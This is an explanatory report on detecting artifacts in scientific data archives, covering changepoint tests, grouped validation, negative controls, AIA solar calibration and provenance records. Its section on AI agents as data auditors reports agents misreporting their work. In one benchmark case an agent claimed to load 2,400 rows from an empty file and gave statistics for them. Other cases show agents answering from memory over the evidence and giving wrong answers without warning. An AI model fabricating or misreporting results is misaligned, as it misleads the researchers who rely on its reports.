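- six window lengths, from 0.1 to 4 seconds

This gives 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 864 pipelines. They combined each with 284 measures of the relationship between two signals, such as correlation, for a total of 245,376 configurations.

To pass, a configuration had to produce a statistically significant difference between patients and healthy people in both datasets, after correction for the number of tests. The results also had to agree across the datasets in direction and relative ordering. Zhan and colleagues checked this agreement with the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many random resamples of the participants. Many configurations gave a significant result in at least one dataset, but only one of the 245,376 (about 0.0004%) passed every test.

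### Whether the criterion is too strict

With so few participants, a real difference could easily fail this test. Suppose patients and healthy people truly differ by half a standard deviation. At the usual 5% significance level, a study the size of the Malaysian one would detect this about half the time, and one the size of the Chinese one a little over 40% of the time. Even with perfect processing, the chance that both would detect it is less than a quarter. Correcting for many tests lowers that chance further.

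There may also be no real difference to find. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that recent reviews found a related measure of asymmetry in depression to be weak or unreliable. If the effect does not exist, a sound criterion should reject nearly every configuration, so a survival rate near zero is little evidence of the pipelines' quality. With so many attempts, the one configuration that survived could have done so by chance.

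The datasets differ in more than their processing. The Chinese study, for example, required patients to have taken no psychiatric drugs for two weeks, and the two studies excluded participants under different rules. A difference in their results could come from the patients or the equipment.

The percentage also depends on which configurations the audit counts. Some pipelines do no cleaning, filtering or artifact removal. Others use 0.1-second windows, which are too short to contain a full cycle of any brain rhythm slower than 10 Hz. Adding more configurations of doubtful quality would lower the survival rate without making the good ones less reliable.

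The variation within each dataset is better evidence for the pipeline argument, because the analysis changes while the participants and recordings stay the same. Zhan and colleagues call the 0.0004% figure a warning sign and say it is specific to their audit. Running the same configurations on a well-established effect, such as the increase in 8–13 Hz activity when people close their eyes, would help show how often the criterion rejects a real effect.

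## Tests that find artifacts before a model is trusted

Researchers found many of the artifacts in the earlier cases by accident, after others had already used the data. A team can also search for artifacts deliberately before it trusts a model. It needs several tests because an artifact can affect the inputs, the target values or both, and can appear in one hospital's data or throughout the archive.

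### Plot the data by date, instrument and software version

The easiest test is to plot each variable's average, spread, minimum, maximum and share of missing values by date, then again by instrument and by software version. Plotting only by date can mislead, because it would mix ESA's reprocessed Sentinel-2 scenes with older copies that lack the offset.

A histogram often shows more than an average. *HadISD* (2012) describes quality checks for a worldwide archive of weather station reports. One check pools a station's readings for the same calendar month over all years and looks for a second cluster in the histogram. At Yokosuka in Japan, it flagged winter readings in which temperatures below 0 °C appeared to have been recorded in Fahrenheit. A temperature of −5 °C would then be recorded as 23 and mistaken for a mild 23 °C. The check fails if the two clusters are about the same size, because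 the data don't show which is correct.

The choice of statistic also affects whether a test finds an artifact. *Homogeneity of 20th Century European Daily Temperature and Precipitation Series* (Wijngaard, Klein Tank and Können, 2003) gives the example of Eelde in the Netherlands. Between 1948 and 1959, the station got a ventilated hut, moved from the city to the airport, and had its sensor lowered. The changes hardly show in the annual mean temperature, but the average gap between the daily maximum and minimum grew by about 1 °C.

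Plots can miss a small step in a noisy record, and they look normal if every record has the same fault.

### Search for changepoints

Breaks are common in long records. MET Norway tested 107 series of maximum temperatures from 1961 to 2020 and found at least one break in 92 of them. Station moves were the most common cause.

A widely used method is the standard normal homogeneity test, which looks for a single step. Tuomenvirta (2002), in *Homogeneity Testing and Adjustment of Climatic Time Series in Finland*, explains the procedure. For temperature, the analyst subtracts the average of neighbouring stations from the station under test, which removes the weather they share. The analyst then standardises the differences by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. For every possible break after year *k* in a record of *n* years, the test calculates

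*T*(*k*) = *k* · *z̄*₁² + (*n* − *k*) · *z̄*₂²

Here *z̄*₁ is the mean of the first *k* standardised differences and *z̄*₂ is the mean of the rest. The largest *T*(*k*) marks the most likely date of a break.

Suppose a record covers 20 years, and the standardised differences average −0.8 in the first ten years and +0.8 in the last ten. Then *T*(10) = 10 × 0.64 + 10 × 0.64 = 12.8. This exceeds both critical values that Wijngaard and colleagues list for 20 years, 6.95 at the 5% level and 9.56 at the 1% level, so the record very probably contains a break.

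These critical values come from simulations of random series without breaks. Rienzner and Ieva ran 30 million simulations for each record length for *Critical values improvement for the Standard Normal Homogeneity Test*. The threshold must be high because the test picks the largest of many values. Good metadata make smaller breaks detectable. If the station's history gives the date of a change in advance, the analyst can test that year alone, and a *T* of about 4 is significant at the 5% level.

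For annual rainfall at Turku airport in Finland from 1960 to 1999, the test statistic *T* was 18.1 in 1979. Staff had moved the gauge within the airport, and it caught about 8% more rain at the new site. After Tuomenvirta raised the earlier values by 8%, the test showed no significant break.

Two opposite breaks can make each other harder to detect. If the 20-year record averages −0.8 for the first five years, +0.8 for the next ten and −0.8 for the last five, the largest *T* is only about 4.3, although each step is as big as before. Rienzner and Ieva recommend methods that search for several breaks at once.

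The test also fails when neighbouring stations change together. If a station records *c* + *a* and its neighbour records *c* + *b*, where *c* is the shared climate and *a* and *b* are the artifacts, the difference is *a* − *b*. When both stations get the same new equipment in the same year, *a* and *b* shift by the same amount, so the difference does not change. This happened in the Soviet Union when rain gauges across the network got new wind shields around 1950. Wijngaard and colleagues detected the break because they tested each station without comparing it to its neighbours.

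Without neighbouring stations for comparison, a real change in climate can look like a break. At Eelde, the mean temperature jumped around 1987. The station's history shows no change at that time, and other Dutch stations have the same jump, so the cause was probably the climate.

### Benchmark results for changepoint methods

For *Benchmarking homogenization algorithms for monthly data*, Venema, Mestre and colleagues (2012) added breaks to simulated European climate records and asked teams to correct the records without knowing where the breaks were. The table shows temperature results from some of the entries that covered all 111 stations. Without correction, the typical error in a station's trend was 1.19 °C per century.

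| Method | Breaks found | Break-free years wrongly flagged | Trend error after correction (°C per century) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASH | 63% | 9% | 0.35 |
| ACMANT | 50% | 3% | 0.63 |
| USHCN (version 52x) | 40% | 1% | 0.61 |
| PRODIGE | 35% | 2% | 0.33 |
| Standard normal homogeneity test (C3SNHT) | 23% | 5% | 0.66 |
| Standard normal homogeneity test (German weather service) | 12% | 1% | 0.73 |
| PMFred, without neighbours | 21% | 1% | 2.52 |

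Finding more breaks did not always give better trends. PRODIGE found only about a third of the breaks but removed most of the trend error, probably because many of those it missed were small. The method that ignored neighbouring stations more than doubled the trend error. MASH's first two figures are not quite comparable with the others, because it dates breaks separately for each month and so reports more of them.

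A later benchmark, *Homogenization of monthly series of temperature and precipitation*, by Guijarro, López and colleagues, tested newer software on simulated networks. With random breaks, the best program, ACMANT, cut the average temperature error from 0.82 to 0.28 °C. Testing without neighbouring stations raised the error to 1.11 °C.

Guijarro and colleagues also shifted the records of many stations in the same direction within about a decade. Most methods still worked well when four in ten stations shifted. When seven in ten or all of them shifted, programs that compare stations pair by pair did best, because the shifts fell on slightly different dates. In another experiment, 36 of 40 stations shifted around 1975, and every method left a false trend in the network.

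### Train a model to identify the instrument

Howard and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital each tumour slide came from, and the same test works in any archive that records instruments, sites or years. A team running it keeps the original inputs but trains a classifier to predict the site instead of the original answer. The team should keep all records from one patient or sample on the same side of the training-test split, so that the classifier can't succeed by recognising a patient it has already seen.

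A high score shows that the inputs contain information about the site, but not that the target model uses it. In the two-detector example, a classifier could identify the detector from its offset even if the target model didn't use the offset. The information also may not be an artifact. A classifier could identify a hospital because its patients differ from those at other hospitals, or the decade of a temperature map because the planet has warmed.

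A low score is only weak reassurance, because a better classifier might succeed where this one failed.

The team should also measure how well the site label alone predicts the answer. In the two-detector example, the label gives 80% accuracy. If positives were equally common on both detectors, the label would give 50%, and the offset would be useless as a shortcut. The offset could still disrupt the model's predictions, as the new item numbers did in intensive care.

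### Hold out whole groups and score each one

After a grouped split, such as preserved-site cross-validation for tumour slides, the team should report the score for every group. Suppose a model has AUROCs of 0.85, 0.83, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.55 at five held-out hospitals. The average of 0.79 hides the fact that the model does little better than chance at the fifth. Five hospitals are also too few to estimate well how often the model would do this badly at a new one, however many patients each hospital has.

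The AUROC within each group, which exposed the shortcut in the two-detector example, is cheap to calculate from predictions the team already has.

The held-out groups may still be easier than the real task, because a model that works on data from past instruments can fail on data from one not yet built. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, advise researchers to write down separately the conditions for calibrating, validating and applying a model. Their example is a glacier model calibrated on recent surface speeds, validated on changes over the last decade, and used to forecast the year 2100.

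Grouped splits still miss faults that every group shares, and they can lower the score simply because the held-out site has unusual patients.

### Run negative controls

A negative control repeats the analysis after removing the real signal. If the score stays high, something other than the signal is producing it. Gihawi and colleagues ran this test on microbes whose raw counts were all zero. A team working with tumour slides could blank out the tissue and leave only the background.

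Another test is to shuffle the answers, but the result depends on how they are shuffled. In the two-detector example, one model uses only the offset and another uses the real signal, and both are 80% accurate. The table shows their scores against shuffled answers, without retraining.

| Answers used for scoring | Model using only the offset | Model using the real signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% |
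| Shuffled across the whole archive | 50% | 50% |
| Shuffled within each detector | 80% | 61% |

Shuffling across the whole archive breaks the link between detector and answer, so both models fall to chance accuracy and the control can't distinguish them. Shuffling within each detector preserves that link and breaks only the one between the real signal and the answer. The offset model then keeps its full accuracy, while the sound model's accuracy falls but stays above 50% because it predicts "positive" more often on the detector where positives are more common.

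If the team retrains on answers shuffled within each detector, any model with access to the offset will learn to use it and score 80%. This control therefore measures how much accuracy the offset alone can provide, not whether the original model relied on it.

These negative controls do not detect bias in the target values. Removing the signal cleanly can also be difficult, because the background of a slide or scan may contain real signs of disease.

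### Plant a known artifact

Adding a suspected artifact to an input can show directly whether a model relies on it. Ntampaka and colleagues describe such a test of the classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's stamp. The classifier labelled a red convertible a horse when the stamp was added to the picture.

Planted artifacts can also test the audit. One person adds artifacts of known size to a copy of the archive, and a colleague who does not know where they are runs the usual checks. Varying the size shows how large an artifact must be for the checks to find it. *Change points and temporal dependence in reconstructions of annual temperature* (2014) reports such a test on simulated series of 150 values, with the middle 50 raised. One changepoint method detected 96% of shifts of one standard deviation, 71% of shifts of 0.75 and only 28% of shifts of 0.5. If an audit using that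 method finds nothing, it has ruled out large shifts but not small ones.

The copy should come from the real archive, because simulated data are too clean. In *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (2026), a monitoring method detected 96.3% of events planted in synthetic sensor data but 80.8% of those planted in real sensor noise. False alarms rose from 0.22 to 3.6 an hour.

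Tests also benefit from including unaltered data that look suspicious. *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (2026) describes control batches with unusual but genuine statistics, such as structures that really lack hydrogen. Someone should then examine the apparent false alarms by hand, because the archive may contain real errors that nobody planted. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) points out that automatic scoring counts finding such an error as a mistake.

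Results from tests with planted faults apply only to the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. *ARGUS* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring particle detectors, makes this point about its own tests. Its machine-learning method detected 45% of planted changes in pulse size, compared with 62% for simple thresholds. The method also detected 21% of planted shifts in pulse timing, while the thresholds detected none.

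### Compare with independent measurements and physical laws

An outside measurement can reveal a fault that affects the whole archive. If two records disagree, as the two versions of the Antarctic sea ice data did, a third can help show which one is wrong. For records A, B and C, if A − B and A − C both jump in the same month but B − C does not, the fault is probably in A.

This reasoning requires the three records to have independent errors, so the team should check where each one got its data.

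Data can be checked against physical laws without a second record for comparison. The net-force check on molecules is one example, and simpler checks flag impossible values, such as a daily minimum above the maximum. Passing such a check is weak evidence that the data are correct, because errors can cancel or stay within the possible range.

### Retrain on a corrected version

If a corrected version of the archive exists, the team can train a copy of the model on each version and compare the results. The team should test both copies on the same outside data, since each would have an advantage on the version it was trained on.

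One training run on each version is rarely enough to compare them. If scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between the two versions' average scores over *m* runs each has a standard error of *s*√(2/*m*). A difference of up to about 2.8*s* could easily be chance with one run each, as could a difference of up to about 1.3*s* with five.

Retraining a model on corrected data can change individual forecasts even when the average score stays the same, as happened with ERA5.1, so an unchanged average does not prove that the artifact was harmless. The correction may also be wrong, so a worse score on the corrected version does not show that the old data were sound.

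### AI agents as data auditors

AI agents, language models that can run code and use other tools, could do much of this work. In 2026, several groups tested whether agents notice hidden faults.

The most direct test is *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents real life-science datasets with identical instructions. Some datasets were clean, and others had planted defects, such as gene positions from mismatched versions of the reference genome or contamination with stray RNA. For full marks, an agent had to diagnose and properly handle the defect, or accept the dataset if it was clean.

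Across eight models, agents earned full marks in 60.8% of these evaluations. Average scores out of 100 ranged from 36.4 for GPT-4.1 to 86.1 for GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Opus 5 averaged 85.3. Agents earned full marks in 34.2% of a harder set of tasks, which involved choosing and checking an analysis. They lost marks for rejecting sound data, and for noticing a limitation but leaving it out of their conclusions. The data-checking tasks included only eight clean datasets per model, so each model's rate of false alarms is uncertain.

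An agent may also answer from memory. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers reversed or withdrew the evidence in a dataset, and agents often ignored the change. Their answers still counted as correct because the benchmark's answer key stayed the same. When the researchers replaced gene names with meaningless codes, the same agents followed the reversed evidence. Hiding familiar names might therefore help an agent audit data better, although the experiment did not test audits.

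Agents can introduce errors of their own. In one case in *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), Claude received a file with nine column headings and no data, then reported loading 2,400 rows and gave statistics for them. In *Fail Loudly* (2026), an existing data-analysis agent gave wrong answers without warning in 405 of 1,054 tasks. A new system that checks the analysis as it runs reduced this to 289 tasks (27%).

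An agent may be poor at auditing its own research. *InquiTree* (2026) describes a test in which false results were planted during a research project, and concludes that more context can make agents favour a coherent story over watching for errors. A separate agent without that context may do better, but a person should still run its code and check basic facts such as the number of rows.

### The order for a small team

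A team with limited means should start with the data and predictions it already has, and train new models only when it needs to:

1. Plot the main statistics by date, instrument and software version, and look for values that break physical laws.
2. Measure how well the site, instrument or year alone predicts the answer.
3. Score the existing model within each group, and against answers shuffled within each group.
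4. Retrain with whole groups held out, starting with the grouping most closely linked to the answer.
5. Compare a sample of records with an independent measurement.
6. Run a changepoint test on the difference between the two, or between neighbouring records, and look up the date of each break.
7. Plant the smallest artifact that would change the scientific conclusion, and repeat the tests that found nothing.
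8. Train a model to identify the instrument if the held-out scores fell and the reason is unclear.
9. Retrain on corrected data if a corrected version exists and the artifact is large enough to matter.

The order of the tests should change when the target is a measured or computed quantity, such as sea temperature or molecular force, because the main danger is then bias in the target values. The independent comparison and the changepoint test should come straight after the plots.

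## Records that let users trace changes in an archive

Researchers can plot data by software version or hold out one instrument's data only if someone recorded which software and instrument produced each value. The Atmospheric Imaging Assembly (AIA), a telescope on NASA's Solar Dynamics Observatory, has photographed the Sun in extreme ultraviolet light since 2010. Its records of this kind are unusually good, but users can still make mistakes with them. AIA's images get dimmer as the telescope ages, and its team publishes a table of corrections.

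### How the correction changes the solar record

Each of AIA's seven extreme-ultraviolet channels dims at its own rate. The dimming may come from organic molecules settling on the optics or from detectors losing sensitivity under ultraviolet light, according to *Modeling channel degradation over time*, a guide to aiapy, the open-source software for AIA data.

The Sun has no feature of constant brightness that could serve as a reference. The AIA team therefore compared AIA with EVE, another instrument on the spacecraft. Rockets carried a near-copy of EVE above the atmosphere for a few minutes at a time to keep EVE's calibration accurate. Part of EVE failed in May 2014, and the team has since relied on a model of the Sun's output between rocket flights. *Multi-Channel Auto-Calibration for the Atmospheric Imaging Assembly using Machine Learning* (dos Santos, Bose and colleagues, 2020) reports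 that this raised the error of the comparison from about 4% to as much as 25%. *Hinode EIS* (2023) lists only three useful rocket flights after the failure, in 2018, 2021 and 2023.

Users correct an image by dividing its brightness by the share of sensitivity the channel still has. Suppose the Sun's true brightness averages 100 at the peak of one solar cycle and 120 at the next, but the channel loses half its sensitivity in between. The raw images show 100 and 60, and dividing the second value by 0.5 restores the 120. If the table wrongly listed the remaining sensitivity as 0.6, the corrected value would be 100 and the two cycles would look equally active.

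In *SuryaBench*, Roy, Hegde and colleagues (2025) describe a dataset of AIA images and magnetic maps for training models. It runs from 2010 to 2024, covering most of solar cycle 24 and the first years of cycle 25. Dimming in the AIA data had obscured the higher activity of cycle 25 relative to cycle 24, and they found that correcting for it restored the difference. Sunspot counts, which do not depend on AIA, also show that cycle 25 is stronger.

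The size of the difference is less certain because the table of correction factors may be out of date. In *Degradation correction factors constant since 2020*, the user ebuchlin found that the factors stop changing in June 2020. If AIA has kept dimming since then, the corrected images make cycle 25 look weaker than it was. The rocket flights of 2021 and 2023 could help the team update the table.

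The correction can also raise pixels above 16,383 units, the most that AIA's detectors can record. For example, a pixel of 12,000 in a channel that has lost half its sensitivity becomes 24,000. Roy and colleagues cap corrected pixels at 16,383. Without a cap, a model could recognise later images by values that the instrument could not have recorded when it was new. However, the cap erases differences among the brightest pixels, such as those in flares.

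### Estimating the dimming from the images alone

Neuberg, Bose and colleagues (2019), in *Auto-Calibration of Remote Sensing Solar Telescopes with Deep Learning*, tested whether a neural network could estimate the dimming without rockets. They multiplied each channel of already corrected images by a random factor between 0.01 and 1, and the network had to estimate these factors without knowing the date. It was trained on images from January to July of 2012 and 2013 and tested on images from August to October.

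dos Santos and colleagues repeated the experiment with more images, from 2010 to 2013. The table shows the share of estimates within 0.05 of the true factor. The baseline method assumes that quiet parts of the Sun always have the same brightness.

| Method | 2019 experiment | 2020 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54% | 51% |
| Network using one channel | 93% | 78% |
| Network using several channels | 100% | 85% |

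Tests on artificial suns suggest that the network does this by using the relationships between a sun's size and brightness and between its brightness in different channels. The network was most accurate when both relationships existed and did no better than guessing when neither did.

dos Santos and colleagues then ran the networks on uncorrected images from 2010 to 2020. The estimates agreed with the official correction to within its 25% uncertainty. In most channels they were closer to version 9 of the table, from 2020, than to version 8, although the training images used version 8. This suggests that the network had learned something about the Sun and was not simply reproducing the old table, but 25% is a wide margin.

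Because the channels dim at different rates, the pattern of dimming across them shows roughly how old the instrument was, although neither experiment had the network estimate an image's date. A flare-forecasting model trained on uncorrected images could learn the approximate year and use it as a shortcut, since flares are more common in some parts of the solar cycle. Correcting the images may not remove every clue, because dividing a dim image by 0.5 doubles its noise as well as its signal.

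The network has not replaced rocket flights for calibration. In *A Foundation Model for the Solar Dynamics Observatory*, Walsh, Gass and colleagues (2024) tested their own model on the same task, and it matched the earlier accuracy but took longer to train. They still describe rocket flights as the current method, and SuryaBench uses the AIA team's table.

### Same images, different corrections

Users need to know which version of the table was used to correct an image, because the table has changed over time. Version 9 altered the correction for every channel from May 2014 onwards and shifted the 171 Å channel by 20% early in the mission.

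Software can also mix versions. In January 2025, aiapy's developers removed the setting that selects a version of the calibration table. One source of the table contains several versions, so without the setting the program could use the wrong one for some dates. wtbarnes compared the degradation factors for 3 November 2010 in the bug report *degradation no longer accounts for possibility of multiple calibration versions*. For the 335 Å channel, the factor was 1.050 from the mixed table and 0.831 from version 10 alone. The program divides by this factor, so the mixed table made the 335 Å image 21% too dim. It made the 94 Å image about 5% too bright. The developers restored the setting in March 2026, according to aiapy's *Full Changelog*.

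SuryaBench came out between those dates. Its description of the correction does not give the table version or the software used, so readers would have to search its code to find out whether the fault affected SuryaBench. SuryaBench also instructs users to multiply by the published factors, whereas aiapy's *correct_degradation* divides by them. Both can be right if one set of factors is the inverse of the other. But a user who multiplied by 0.5 instead of dividing by it would get a quarter of the correct brightness.

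In *Surya*, Roy, Schmude and colleagues (2025) trained a foundation model on corrected AIA images and stated that the remaining variation is "predominantly physical in origin". That claim depends on how accurate the table of correction factors is. Their training data end in 2019, so they avoid the years when the correction factors no longer change.

### What a record should hold

Each item in an archive needs a record with seven kinds of information. Items with the same history can share one.

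- Instrument: the individual device, with the dates of its installation and repairs.
- Calibration version: the table or formula, and whether to add, subtract, multiply or divide.
- Software version and settings: enough for someone else to repeat the calculation.
- Processing history: every step in order, including corrections already made. This would help prevent errors such as subtracting the Sentinel-2 offset twice.
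- Known faults: their dates, size and likely effect.
- Uncertainty: the expected error, and which sources of error it leaves out.
- Fixed version identifier: a name or link that always leads to the same copy of the data.

Even small faults belong in an archive's records. *Revised Point-Spread Functions for the Atmospheric Imaging Assembly* (2024) describes faint ghost images of the Sun in AIA data, which come from outdated calibrations and are usually below 1% of the Sun's brightness. These ghost images hardly affect measurements of bright regions but can spoil measurements of very dark ones.

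Here is an entry for one value in an invented temperature archive:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Maximum temperature at station 0417 on 14 March 1998: 11.7 °C |
| Instrument | Electronic thermometer, serial number 2231; replaced a glass thermometer on 2 May 1996 |
| Calibration version | Table C4, issued 10 January 2001: add 0.3 °C to the reading |
| Software version and settings | TempClean 2.6; rejects readings more than 8 °C from the average of neighbouring stations |
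| Processing history | Original reading 11.4 °C; calibration C4 added on 12 February 2001; no other adjustment |
| Known faults | Shelter fan unreliable from June 1997 to April 1998; readings up to 0.5 °C too warm on calm, sunny days |
| Uncertainty | Standard error 0.2 °C, excluding the fan fault |
| Fixed version identifier | Release 3.2, with its own permanent link; release 3.1 remains available |

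With the entry, a user can recover the original reading by subtracting 0.3 °C and avoid adding the calibration again. A team training a model could hold out all data from thermometer 2231, or leave out the months with the faulty fan. If a later study finds a mistake in table C4, the archive can find every value that used it.

### What existing schemes capture

Several schemes cover parts of this list. A datasheet for a dataset contains answers to a standard set of questions about why and how people made the dataset and what its limits are. Croissant, a machine-readable format from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes a dataset's files and fields.

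PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is better suited to tracing individual items. It links entities, such as files, to the activities that produced them and the people, organisations or programs responsible. A corrected AIA image would link to the correction step, which would link to the raw image and to the versions of the correction table and aiapy used. After the 2025 fault was discovered, an archive with such links could have listed every image that the faulty versions of aiapy had corrected. PROV supplies only the structure, so an archive's staff must still choose what to record.

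A versioned identifier, such as a separate DOI (a permanent link) for each release, shows which copy a study used, but not how that copy differs from the previous one.

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a 32-item checklist for studies that use machine learning to support a scientific claim. Researchers use it to report a link that uniquely identifies the dataset, the data's sources and collection dates, where the findings might not hold, and every transformation from the raw data to the form the model uses. But what counts as raw depends on where the researchers start. Someone who downloads MRI scans that already contain padding could list every later step and still miss the padding.

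| Scheme | What it describes | Main strength | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A whole dataset | Purpose, collection and limits | History of individual items |
| Croissant | Files and fields | Software can read it | Reasons for changes in the values |
| PROV | Items and processing steps | Traces a value back to its sources | No requirement to report faults or uncertainty |
| Versioned identifier | One release | Identifies the exact copy | Differences between releases |
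| REFORMS | One study | Links the data to the scientific claim | Steps taken before the researchers got the data |

An archive could give each release its own identifier, store the processing history in PROV, and explain known faults in a datasheet.

### How often published datasets document their history

*On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) used a language model to help check 4,041 data papers, which are articles written mainly to describe a dataset. The papers appeared in two journals between 2015 and mid-2023. For comparison, the study also checked 232 dataset papers from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

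| Information | Journal papers that include it | NeurIPS papers that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on where the data apply | 8.14% | 65.08% |
| Plans for maintenance, such as updates and corrections | 0.42% | 53.88% |

By contrast, 96.1% of the journal papers named the data's sources and the equipment or other infrastructure used to collect them. These figures are generous because any mention of a subject counted, however brief. A paper could name a scanner without giving its software version or calibration, which the study did not check separately. The study also covered only datasets with a published description, so archives as a whole may be less well documented.

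The journals' authors mostly documented what the submission guidelines asked for. The NeurIPS track encourages authors to follow documentation schemes such as datasheets, and about 91% of its papers had an attachment that did this. This suggests that clear requests lead authors to document more, although machine learning researchers may also be more used to writing about these subjects. Limits on use appeared in 12.37% of papers in *Scientific Data* but only 0.68% in *Data in Brief*. Across both journals, the share rose from 3.3% in 2016 to 12.35% in 2022.

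Kapoor and colleagues cite a review of submissions to the main NeurIPS conference. About half included code and data in 2018. After the organisers introduced a checklist in 2019, more than 75% did, even though sharing remained optional. The review had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the checklist.

Promises to provide information later are much less reliable. Kapoor and colleagues also cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had offered to share their data on request. In 93% of cases, people who asked did not get the data.

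### Cost, lost knowledge and privacy

Storage is a small part of the cost of keeping a record for every image. AIA takes an image in each of its seven extreme-ultraviolet channels every 12 seconds, or about 260 million images over 14 years. At one kilobyte each, the records would total about 260 gigabytes. The full archive of AIA and its companion instrument exceeds 22 petabytes, more than 80,000 times as much.

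The larger burden is on people's time. REFORMS describes how two editors of a journal special issue tried to reproduce the results of 12 papers from the authors' code and data. After 13 months and dozens of emails, they had succeeded with seven. Even installing the right software versions was difficult. Recording versions as the work happens should take much less effort than reconstructing them later.

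A new standard cannot recover information that nobody recorded, such as the date a station changed its thermometer. A changepoint test may suggest a date, but archivists should label it as inferred. They should also enter "unknown" where information is missing, because users may take an empty "known faults" field to mean that there were no faults.

Privacy can limit what an archive publishes. MIMIC-III's curators shifted dates to protect patients, but this also hides when practices changed. Curators can often still release the software version or a coded instrument number if these do not help identify anyone. Kapoor and colleagues suggest releasing synthetic data when the real data must stay private. This helps other researchers run the code, but the synthetic data may not contain artifacts that its makers did not know about.

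Even a complete record doesn't help users who ignore it. WeatherBench, for example, dropped ERA5's uncertainty estimates. Software can also hide warnings. In May 2024, aiapy's developers turned a warning about several valid table entries for the same date into a debugging message, which most users never see. The version fault followed eight months later. wtbarnes proposed making the program stop with an error if it finds more than one version, which would protect users who never read the documentation.

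Records can also contradict each other. In aiapy's log, the December 2025 entry lists one source of the correction table as the default, but the March 2026 entry records a switch to that source from another. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues found a similar problem with research funding, which papers disclosed more often in their text than in their metadata.

### What public programmes require

The White House's November 2025 executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* sets up a programme to train scientific foundation models on federal datasets built up over decades. The US Department of Energy runs the programme.

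The order covers provenance in general terms. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), it requires the department to identify initial data and model assets, with digitisation, standardisation, metadata and provenance tracking. The department has 120 days to do this and to plan how to add datasets from other sources, according to another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. That deadline fell in March 2026.

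As the two firms summarise it, the order does not specify which fields a provenance record must contain. An agency might therefore record that an image came from AIA but omit the version of the correction table, which a user would need to detect the aiapy fault. The department could fix this by requiring calibration and software versions for every dataset it accepts.

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data used to train high-risk AI systems, but it exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. It therefore does not cover many models trained on scientific archives.

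As a different kind of safeguard, Walsh and colleagues propose giving each scientific foundation model a principal investigator, as a scientific instrument has, and a working group that includes the people who supply the data. Those suppliers could then tell the model's developers directly when a calibration changes.
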